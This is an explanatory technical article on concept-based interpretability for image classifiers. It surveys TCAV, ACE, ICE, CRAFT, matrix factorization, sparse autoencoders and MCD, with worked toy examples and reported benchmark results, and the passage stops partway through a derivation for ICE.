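# Concept-based explanations of vision models: extraction, Shapley attribution and their assumptions

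## Concepts as directions in a vision model's activations

Concept-based explanation methods describe why an image classifier gave a particular answer. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. The methods use visual properties that people have words for, such as "ears", "fur" or "grass", and score each one's importance to the decision. Researchers look for these properties in the numbers the network computes between the pixels and the answer. They have developed these methods since about 2017, largely on networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

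Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of an animal on a lawn "rabbit". The older kind of explanation, a heatmap (or saliency map), colours each region of the image by its influence on the "rabbit" score. A bright patch over the animal's head shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network responded to the long ears, the texture of the fur or the outline of the head against the grass. A concept explanation would be a short list of scores for "ears", "fur" and perhaps "grass", with a small score for "grass". When an algorithm finds the concepts, a person names them after looking at example images.

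In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a ResNet50, a widely used classifier, that labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The heatmap did not show why, but their concept method returned two properties. They interpreted these as "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they shovel snow. Although the names are the researchers' own, they make the error understandable.

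Heatmaps can also mislead people. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers then studied heatmaps from two of these networks and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. The heatmaps led them to the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the workers were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study tested only two heatmap techniques on one artificial task, so 52% should not be taken as a general rate, but it is a poor result for such a simple question.

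### From pixels to class scores

Concept methods split the network at a layer the analyst chooses. The encoder $h$ turns the image $x$ into an activation, an array of numbers, and the head $g$ turns the activation into the output, so the whole model is $f(x) = g(h(x))$.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the activation is usually a spatial feature map, which is a coarse grid of image positions with a vector at each one. Each entry of the vector belongs to a channel, which responds to some visual pattern. The final feature map in the original GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, is a 7 × 7 grid. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) modified the network to produce a 14 × 14 grid and get sharper heatmaps.

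Many such networks finish in three short steps. Global average pooling averages each channel over all $n$ grid positions, which leaves a single vector. If $a_k(p)$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, the pooled value is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p a_k(p).$$

A final linear layer multiplies the pooled values by weights specific to each class $c$ and adds a constant. The result is the logit, the raw class score:

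$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,F_k + b_c.$$

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, $P_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. With a logit of 2.5 for "rabbit" and 0.5 for "hare", and no other classes, the probability of "rabbit" is about 88%. If the "hare" logit falls, that probability rises even though the "rabbit" logit stays the same. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this dependence on other classes.

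Pooling discards location. If the pattern for "ears" moves from one corner of the grid to another and nothing else changes, the pooled vector stays the same. The link back to location survives on paper, however, because the sums can change places:

$$s_c - b_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(p).$$

The inner sum is the contribution of position $p$ to the logit. Zhou and colleagues plot these contributions as a heatmap, called the class activation map, leaving out the constant and the factor $1/n$. The heatmap adds up all the channels at each position, so it combines ears and fur at the same spot into one number.

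Newer vision models are often transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. The version used in the paper produces 261 tokens per image, each made up of 768 numbers. Most of the tokens belong to patches, and these take the place of the grid of activations in a convolutional network.

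### Learning a direction from labelled examples

Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in directions of activation space, which are combinations of units, because the simplest approach, treating each channel as a concept, fails. Single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, and a network can represent more properties than it has units.

To find the direction for a concept such as stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, and runs both through the encoder. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept direction $v$, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), is the vector perpendicular to that boundary that points to the striped side.

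The next step measures whether the direction matters for a class such as "zebra". For each zebra image, one asks how the zebra logit changes when the activation moves a tiny step along $v$. This is a directional derivative, the dot product of the logit's gradient with the concept direction:

$$D_c(x) = \nabla g_c(h(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score ("testing with CAVs") is the fraction of images in the class for which this number is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit in 180 of 200 zebra images, the score is 0.9.

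The score uses only the sign of each directional derivative, so a concept that slightly raises the logit in every image scores 1, the same as a concept that dominates the decision. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead. If the activations come from the layer just before a purely linear head, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Using an earlier layer avoids this, but Fel and colleagues point out in *CRAFT* that the gradients of large networks are noisy, and that the noise grows with the distance from the output.

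Any two sets of images yield a direction, but it may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keeping a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer of GoogLeNet, this test rejected a "dotted" direction that had scored high for zebras. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores followed the approximate ground truth that the heatmaps had failed to convey. The method also exposed a flaw in a medical model that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade scored high for the mild grade, and the model did often rate mild cases as moderate.

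A direction captures whatever its example images have in common. When the same researchers trained a direction on pictures of "CEOs" and sorted photographs of stripes by their closeness to it, pinstripes ranked highest.

The larger limitation is the need for labelled examples. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that someone has to supply images for every concept tested, that the list of possible concepts is endless, and that people will pick the ones they already expect. Their own method, ACE, groups pieces of images without labels. Applied to the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys above the ball, a result that an analyst testing only "ball" and "hoop" would have missed. The researchers then inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

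### The shared assumption and the two steps

Automatic methods keep the idea of directions and drop the labels. They assume that an activation $a$ is roughly a weighted sum of a modest number of concept directions:

$$a \approx u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_m v_m.$$

The set of directions $v_i$ is the dictionary, the weights $u_i$ are the concept strengths for this image, and the sum on the right is the reconstruction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main automatic methods up to that time all fit this form and work in two steps. Extraction finds the dictionary and the strengths, for example by factorizing a large matrix of activations. Importance scoring then gives each concept a number for its effect on the output, using TCAV or another rule such as Shapley values, which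 divide a total among contributors. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, still build on these two steps. Scoring cannot correct a bad dictionary, because even accurate scores would rank the wrong concepts.

A single direction is often not enough to represent a concept. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) compares methods on VGG16, another convolutional classifier, and reports that a standard one-direction technique split a single "nose" concept into two directions. The technique also had to split varied things such as colourful shirts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) therefore defines a concept as a low-dimensional subspace, a flat region spanned by several directions. The paper argues that if a layer is followed only by a linear head, structures more general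 than subspaces cannot be distinguished.

The linear representation hypothesis is a stricter version of this assumption. It holds that a layer encodes far more concepts than it has dimensions, that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few are active at once. Fel and colleagues applied it to DINOv2 using a dictionary of 32,000 directions, with at most eight active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for over 88% of the variation in the activations. Other results fit the hypothesis less well. The directions clustered more than it predicts, some formed opposite pairs, and the tokens within one image formed smooth, connected clouds. The researchers suggest that concepts may instead be bounded regions around typical cases, so that a token lies near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. This remains a hypothesis, and the 88% figure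 doesn't favour either account, because sums of directions would approximate the activations well under both.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the computation that the model performs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies directly to vision models.

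They argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

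This affects how to read much of the evidence for concept methods. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six image pieces. Participants were right 99% of the time with automatically found concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled ones. This shows that people find the concepts coherent, but not that the network uses them, which the researchers tested separately by adding and removing concepts. Conversely, *FaCT* (2025), which builds a model for faithful concept explanations, acknowledges that its concepts need not be interpretable.

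Faithfulness is also independent of whether the prediction is correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that distinguishes faithfulness from giving a sound argument for the right answer. If a model labels an astronaut a shovel because of "dirt" and "ski pants", an explanation that lists those properties is faithful, even though they are bad reasons for the label. For the same reason, Fel and colleagues in *CRAFT* extract a class's concepts from the images that the model assigns to that class, including misclassified ones.

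Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any simplification loses information. They propose rating faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

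### Models trained to use concepts

TCAV, ACE and similar methods explain a trained network without changing it, whereas a concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in during training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network on images labelled with both a class and concepts. One layer has exactly one unit per named concept, and the prediction depends on the image only through that layer. For knee X-rays the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, and for birds they are 112 attributes such as wing colour. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value and get a new prediction.

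Bottleneck models need concept annotations for training, and they are sometimes less accurate than standard networks. On bird species, the best bottleneck model had an error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for a standard network, while on the X-rays it did slightly better than the standard one. A standard network, which is not trained to predict named concepts, may not contain a clean direction for each of them. Linear classifiers trained on a standard network's activations got the bird attributes wrong 9.3% of the time, about three times the bottleneck models' rate.

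A model whose units are named after concepts does not necessarily give faithful explanations. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concept predictions back to the pixels and found that the predictions did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, so a unit labelled "wing colour" may depend on something other than the wing. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other.

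The distinction between the two families has also become less clear. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes ways to convert a trained network into a bottleneck model, one of which needs concept annotations for only a small part of the data. Substitute labels can be used where true annotations are missing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives the condition under which this works, which is that errors in the labels do not correlate systematically with the features the network has learned. For example, random mistakes about which birds have webbed feet would do no harm, but labelling every bird photographed over water as web-footed would be harmful if the network has a feature for water.

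## How concepts are extracted automatically

An automatic method starts from activations alone. The analyst runs many images through the encoder and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $A$, which has one column per channel. A row may stand for a whole image, a piece of one or a single position in a feature map. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues describe extraction as a search for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

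$$\min_{U,\,V}\; \lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2.$$

The columns of the dictionary $V$ are the concept directions, and each row of $U$ holds the strengths for one activation. Extraction minimizes the squared error summed over all entries of the matrix.

Different sets of concept directions can satisfy this objective equally well, because for any invertible matrix $M$, the pair $UM$ and $V(M^{-1})^\top$ gives exactly the same reconstruction as $U$ and $V$. Each method therefore adds a constraint, which determines what counts as a concept.

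The objective also leaves out the head of the network, so a direction enters the dictionary because it helps reconstruct the activations, whether or not the class score depends on it. In an example from Fel and colleagues, grass in photographs of St Bernards may account for much of the activation but matter little for recognizing the dog.

Once the dictionary is fixed, the method needs one rule for computing the strengths of a new activation and another for rebuilding the activation from those strengths. Kůr and colleagues call this pair a concept autoencoder. The methods below all rebuild the activation as a sum of directions, some with an added constant, and differ mainly in how they compute the strengths.

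### K-means

In a toy example, a layer with two channels produces the activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) for three images, and we want to extract two concepts. The first image might show only long ears, the second only fur, and the third some of each.

K-means, the clustering algorithm behind ACE, sorts the activations into groups and represents each group by its average, or centroid. In the factorization, each row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the columns of $V$ are the centroids. With only two groups, two of the three activations must share a group. If the mixed activation (2, 2) joins (0, 4), their centroid is (1, 3), which differs from both members by 1 in each channel, so the squared error is 2 for each and 4 in total. Joining (4, 0) gives the same total, while grouping the two pure activations together gives 16.

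A k-means concept is a recurring pattern, a place in activation space where many real activations lie close together. K-means cannot represent an activation as a combination of concepts, which Fel and colleagues regard as the method's main weakness. It also cannot show how strongly a concept is present, because the strength is always 1. However, its reconstructions stay within the range of real activations because each one is an average of them, though it may not match any single activation, as (1, 3) shows.

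### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular and of length 1, or $V^\top V = I$ in matrix form. The strengths can take any value, positive or negative. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other choice of the same number of directions gives a smaller squared error.

For the toy activations, the two directions are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The strength on the first is about 2.83 for all three images. The strength on the second is about 2.83 for the ears, −2.83 for the fur and 0 for the mixture. The two directions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the first measures total activity and the second measures ears minus fur, so neither represents ears or fur alone.

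PCA usually subtracts the average activation first, which here is (2, 2). This removes the activity common to all three images. The second direction then accounts for all the remaining variation, because the three points lie on a line. Fel and colleagues warn of the same effect in real networks. If a dog's head appears in every picture of the class "dog", it adds nothing to the variation, and PCA may not return it as a concept.

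A PCA concept is an axis along which the activations vary. PCA handles related concepts badly when their directions are not perpendicular, and training does not force a network to use perpendicular directions for related concepts such as the parts of an animal.

PCA can also produce reconstructions that the layer could not have output. Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but PCA's reconstructions can contain negative values. For example, if the third toy activation were (0, 0) instead of (2, 2), and the analyst subtracted the average and kept one direction, PCA would reconstruct (4, 0) as roughly (3.3, −0.7).

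### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of $U$ and $V$ to be zero or positive. On the toy data, it can produce the directions (4, 0) and (0, 4), with strengths of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The mixed activation is then half of one concept plus half of the other, and the error is zero.

NMF concepts can only add to one another, never cancel, so each one is a part of the whole, which is close to what people mean by "ears" or "fur". The directions need not be perpendicular, so similar parts can have similar directions. However, NMF cannot represent a concept that lowers a channel's activation. Its reconstructions are never negative, which avoids PCA's most obvious fault, but they can still fall outside the data because NMF allows any parts to be combined in any amounts, including combinations that no image contains.

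Kůr and colleagues describe ICE, a 2021 method in which the analyst picks a class, collects images of it and chooses the number of concepts. ICE takes the feature maps just before global average pooling and makes one row from each grid position, so 100 images on a 7 × 7 grid give 4,900 rows. It then fits the strengths and the dictionary together. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and solves only for the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the feature map. This gives each concept a map of strengths over the image. The images with the highest average strength for a concept help the analyst name it.

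CRAFT, like ICE, uses NMF, so both methods need activations without negative values. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) could not include either method in a test on a vision transformer for this reason. Two variants of NMF accept negative activations. Semi-NMF keeps the concept strengths non-negative but lets the concept directions contain negative values, and Convex-NMF builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations.

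### The 2023 comparison

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods in 2023 on the penultimate layer of three convolutional networks, using ten ImageNet classes. They report 16,000 images per class, presumably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs per class. Each cell gives the values for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
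|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |
| Distance between real and reconstructed distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |

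The sparsity figures only make sense as the share of strengths that are zero, although the paper's text defines sparsity as the share that are not zero. K-means uses one concept per activation, so a value of 0.95 implies a dictionary of about 20 concepts. The out-of-distribution score measures how far a reconstruction lies from the nearest real activations. The last row compares the full set of reconstructions with the full set of real activations, which reveals when a method places every reconstruction near real data but clusters them around a few points.

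PCA reconstructs best, as the theorem guarantees, but NMF is only 0.02 to 0.03 behind despite its constraint, and k-means trails by 0.11 or 0.12. NMF also leaves roughly half of the strengths or more at zero, while PCA leaves none. On the out-of-distribution score, NMF ties with k-means on two networks and falls between the other two methods on EfficientNetV2. The gap of 0.01 on MobileNetV2 is too small to be meaningful. The researchers concluded that NMF was the best compromise and used it for the rest of their work.

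Even the best of these reconstructions is rough. At an error of 0.54, the missing part of a ResNet50 activation is about half as long as the activation itself. The researchers also applied the methods to four successive blocks of ResNet50, and the last one tended to score best on the measures. Their table includes no transformers or sparse autoencoders, although their general formula covers sparse autoencoders.

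### Subspaces and a residual

The methods so far represent each concept with one direction or one centroid. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* uses a subspace instead and finds the subspaces in two stages. First, sparse subspace clustering writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. A point on a plane through the origin can be written using only two others from the same plane, so the combination for an activation tends to use others from its own subspace, and the algorithm groups these together. Second, PCA within each group finds the directions that span the subspace, and an estimate of the group's intrinsic dimension sets how many directions to keep.

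The concepts usually leave part of activation space uncovered. MCD collects every direction perpendicular to all of them into a residual, and then splits each activation into parts:

$$a = a^{(1)} + a^{(2)} + \dots + a^{(m)} + a^{\perp}.$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ lies in the subspace of concept $i$, and $a^{\perp}$ lies in the residual. The length of $a^{(i)}$ serves as the concept strength. The parts always add up to the original activation, which is why the method can later give scores that add up. But a single part may not resemble a real activation, since it can contain negative values.

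The strengths are meaningful only if the split is unique. The paper assumes that no two subspaces overlap, but this does not guarantee a unique split. For example, three different lines in one plane do not overlap, yet a vector in that plane can be divided among them in many ways. The split is unique only if no subspace overlaps with the span of all the others. With a few hundred directions in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions, this condition is unlikely to fail in practice.

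To compare methods, the paper asks how many concepts it takes to cover a given share of what the classifier uses. If $w$ is the weight vector for a class in the final linear layer and $w^{\perp}$ is its part in the residual, the covered share is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

On ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet50, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average to reach $\eta = 0.5$, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. But the average MCD concept had 44.2 dimensions, so the concepts together contained over 200 directions, more than PCA used. MCD therefore gives the analyst fewer concepts to inspect, though each has many more dimensions than a single PCA direction.

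Because larger subspaces can always raise $\eta$, the paper also examined how distinct the subspaces were. A variant that replaced subspace clustering with k-means needed only 2.7 concepts, but these were broad and hard to tell apart. In the two variants with perpendicular concepts, one concept covered the whole object and the rest were barely active. On a picture of a golden retriever, both of these variants put the head and the fur into the same concept, whereas MCD separated them.

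MCD measures a concept's strength only as the length of a vector in the concept's subspace, so the strength does not show which of several appearances is present, and opposite vectors count equally. Another limitation is the residual, which contains half of the squared length of the weight vector at $\eta = 0.5$. For one photograph of a police van, the residual mainly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the class logit. Kumar and Ahuja object that such a residual has no interpretation and cannot appear in the explanation a user sees, so part of what the method appears to cover is left unexplained.

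### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that computes the strengths in a single step, instead of solving a separate problem for every new activation. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the usual form, which in the notation used here is

$$u = \sigma\big(W(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat a = Vu + b.$$

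The matrix $W$ compares the activation $a$ with one pattern per concept to give each concept a strength, the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero, and $V$ turns the rest back into an activation $\hat a$. Training adjusts $W$, $V$ and the constant vector $b$ to make $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most strengths at zero.

Designs differ mainly in how they force strengths to zero. The original version uses a ReLU and adds a penalty on the size of the strengths. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest strengths for each activation, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each concept. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the early concepts must give a usable reconstruction by themselves.

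*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that SAEs usually rely on a form of the linear representation hypothesis. Their dictionaries have more directions than the activation has dimensions. The toy example shows why SAEs combine sparsity with extra directions. If only one strength may be non-zero, two directions cannot represent all three activations. Adding a third direction, (1, 1), allows each activation to be reconstructed exactly with one active concept.

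In the same example, the new direction represents "ears and fur together", although the two merely appeared in the same image. Klotz and colleagues list this merging of concepts that occur together, called feature composition, as a known fault of SAEs. The opposite is feature splitting, where one concept breaks up into several, for instance "striped belly" into a stripe pattern and a belly region. In feature absorption, a general concept stops responding to cases that a more specialized one covers. For example, "dog" may not respond to poodles because "poodle" already does.

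An SAE concept is a direction that is rarely active but helps the reconstruction when it is. Its strengths are never negative, but its direction can have negative entries, so the method works on transformers, whose activations can be negative. The directions are not constrained to stay close to the data, so they can point to regions that contain no real activations.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on several large vision models, training on all of ImageNet. For DINOv2, this meant more than 250 million tokens in each of 50 passes. Ordinary deep-learning software can train an SAE in batches at this scale, but the usual algorithms for k-means, PCA and NMF are not built for it. With 2,000 concepts and 90% of the concept strengths at zero, a TopK autoencoder accounted for 89.5% of the variation in DINOv2's activations, compared with 67.4% for Semi-NMF and 55.5%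 for Convex-NMF. The researchers had to train the two NMF methods by gradient descent for this comparison, so a dedicated NMF solver might score differently on a smaller problem.

The same test confirmed that the directions drift away from the data. On a score for the distance between dictionary directions and real activations, the TopK autoencoder had 0.551 and Convex-NMF had 0.087, where lower is better. (The 2023 study scored reconstructions, not directions, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.)

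The archetypal SAE corrects this by making every direction a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of tokens is impractical, so the researchers first reduced them to 32,000 k-means centroids. A relaxed version, which adds a small, bounded correction to each direction, lowered the distance score to 0.060 and still accounted for 89.3% of the variation. The researchers' main aim was to make repeated training runs agree, which they often don't with standard SAEs.

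They also set up a test with a known answer. They made twelve sets of images, each image a collage of four objects drawn from a pool of 9 to 20, and gave every method exactly as many concepts as there were objects. A method scored well if, for each object, the strength of some concept showed whether the object was present. On DINOv2, k-means was right 76.8% of the time, PCA 79.8%, Semi-NMF 83.0%, the TopK autoencoder 81.4% and the archetypal version 94.8%. If the objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be correct between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the size of the pool, so most of the methods had learned little about which objects were there. However, an artificial collage may be harder to separate into its objects than an ordinary photograph.

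On natural images, the relaxed version produced some concepts that nobody would have thought to label in advance. One of DINOv2's 16,000 concepts responded to the shadows of dogs, and another to barbers but not to their customers.

Properties that vary continuously, such as colour or temperature, are harder to extract. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that in the language model Llama 3.1 the activations for such properties lie along curves and curved surfaces. An SAE can represent a curve with a small fixed group of directions that span the region containing it, or with many directions that each cover a short stretch. The researchers found that SAEs tend to mix the two, so no single direction captures the whole property.

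The number of concepts allowed to be active at once also matters. In a synthetic test with 128 dimensions and 512 directions, the autoencoder recovered the curves best with about four active directions. The evidence comes from text and artificial data, so it is only a reason for caution with images. It suggests that a vision concept that looks oddly specific, such as a head turned at one angle, could be one part of a continuous range.

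### How many concepts

In all of these methods, the analyst chooses the number of concepts. ICE uses 10 per class, ACE and CRAFT use 25, and the archetypal study tried dictionaries of 512 to 32,000 directions. Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers have usually set the number arbitrarily. People can keep only a few concepts in mind, but a short list may leave out much of what the network uses.

To study this trade-off, they fitted seven extraction methods with growing numbers of concepts to a ResNet50 that recognizes 101 kinds of object. They measured how well a simple weighted sum of the concept strengths predicted the network's outputs for all classes. ICE, CRAFT and two other methods barely improved as concepts were added, or got worse. SAEs improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and a later variant of it improved steadily before levelling off, so for those two it is sensible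 to stop adding concepts at that point.

MCD adds concepts until $\eta$ reaches a chosen level. The number needed depends heavily on the network, even when the architecture is the same, so a number that works for one model is a poor guide for another. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts gave $\eta = 0.89$ on the original ResNet50 but 0.49 on a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure. Averaged over ten classes, $\eta$ was lower with 30 concepts on the newer network than with three on the original.

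*Archetypal SAE* tests whether a very large SAE dictionary finds more of what the network uses. It compares each class's weight vector in the final layer with the most similar direction in the dictionary, where a similarity of 1 is a perfect match. For ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, the average similarity for a TopK autoencoder was 0.17 with both 512 and 32,000 directions, while for a relaxed archetypal version it rose from 0.12 to 0.56. This measure favours concepts that resemble whole classes. A dictionary that correctly separated "ears" from "fur" could score low, because neither concept has to match the weight vector for "rabbit".

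Klotz and colleagues used human annotations to test the effect of size in SAEs trained on DINOv2 and on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. For each annotated attribute, they searched for a small group of SAE concepts active on the images with that attribute. They then took pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. If the matching is sound, the concepts matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

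Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their concepts tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes. Part of the better match is an artefact, because with more directions it is more likely that one will match an annotation by chance, and even an untrained SAE scores higher as it grows. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the untrained score, and they recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their paired images are a stronger test than the annotations, because a concept can match an annotation merely by responding to something that often appears alongside the annotated feature.

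### One dictionary per class or one for all

ACE, ICE and CRAFT build a separate dictionary for each class. This keeps each dictionary short and fits it closely to one kind of image, but the total is still large. With 25 concepts per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes produce 25,000 directions, about as many as a large SAE has. The dictionaries also aren't linked across classes. The "fur" directions for rabbits and hares come from separate fits, so someone has to work out whether they are the same.

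A more serious problem, according to Kumar and Ahuja, is that a dictionary fitted only to rabbits reconstructs the activation for a picture of a car badly, because that activation is unlike any it was fitted to. The network still computes a "rabbit" score for the car, and a full account of the network's behaviour has to cover that score. They consider this one of the main reasons class-specific methods predict the network's outputs poorly.

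SAEs are usually shared across all classes, while MCD leaves the choice to the analyst. Sharing removes one of PCA's weaknesses, since a dog's head no longer appears in every image once the data include cars and teapots. But the objective sums errors over all images, so a pattern found in only one class out of a thousand contributes little to the total. A small shared dictionary will therefore tend to leave that pattern out to fit common ones better.

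## Image segments, crops and spatial feature maps

The extraction methods described so far work on any matrix of activations, whatever its rows represent. But to claim that a classifier responds to a rabbit's ears, we have to link activations to parts of images, and how we do that depends on what each row represents. If a row comes from a piece cut out of the photograph, its location is certain, but the network has processed an unnatural image. Taking the row from one position in the feature map of the whole photograph avoids this problem but makes the location less certain. ACE, ICE, CRAFT and a newer method called HU-MCD handle this trade-off in different ways.

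### ACE: segments cut out and enlarged

In ACE, each row is one segment of a photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a later version of GoogLeNet, using 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They divided each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, with a fast algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. This gives 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class. The larger segments can capture whole objects, and the smaller ones can capture textures.

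ACE then turns each segment into a separate image by stretching it to the network's input size, ignoring the original proportions, and filling the area outside its outline with grey. The encoder processes this image, and the resulting activation becomes one row. The researchers chose a fairly late layer as a compromise, because earlier layers are better for matching colours and textures and later ones for matching objects.

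K-means sorts the rows into 25 clusters. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It also drops clusters whose segments come from only a few photographs, such as many pieces of the same lawn. TCAV uses the segments in each remaining cluster as example images to learn a direction, then scores that direction on whole photographs of the class.

The method therefore assumes that the network encodes an isolated, enlarged segment much as it encodes the same part within the whole image. If this is false, a direction learned from enlarged ears on a grey background may not match the ears of a rabbit in a field. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportion. Encouragingly, one of their clusters contained two car windows although one was twice as big as the other. The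 grey filling is harder to defend, and Fel and colleagues object in *CRAFT* that it can bias the explanation because the network may react to the filling itself.

To test whether the concepts affect the network's predictions, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same classes and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. They then added or removed concepts, starting with the most important. Adding the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also removed concepts in random order for comparison. This controls for the number of concepts removed but not for how much of the image they cover, and removing most of an object would impair any classifier.

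A second test placed segments from a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For over half of the classes, it was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. For example, basketball jerseys scattered over a blank background could be enough for the network to predict "basketball". The network clearly uses information in the isolated parts, and for these classes it needs little information about how the parts fit together.

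People also found the concepts meaningful. Thirty participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6% of the time. When they described it in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. However, ACE sometimes produced apparent duplicates. It returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts, and the researchers could not tell whether the network treats them differently or the clustering had split one concept.

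### ICE: one row for each position

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, a method that keeps the image whole. Each position in the image's feature map becomes a row of the matrix that NMF factorizes. This works because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so the vectors for different regions are comparable. An ear at the top left and an ear at the bottom right should produce similar rows, and NMF can then find a direction they share.

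Besides the non-negative activations that NMF requires, ICE benefits from a head that consists only of global average pooling and a linear layer. Let $u_i(p)$ be the strength of concept $i$ at position $p$, and let $r(p)$ be the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Writing a bar for the average over positions, the logit for class $c$ becomes

$$s_c = \sum_i (w_c \cdot v_i)\,\bar u_i + w_c \cdot \bar r + b_c.$$

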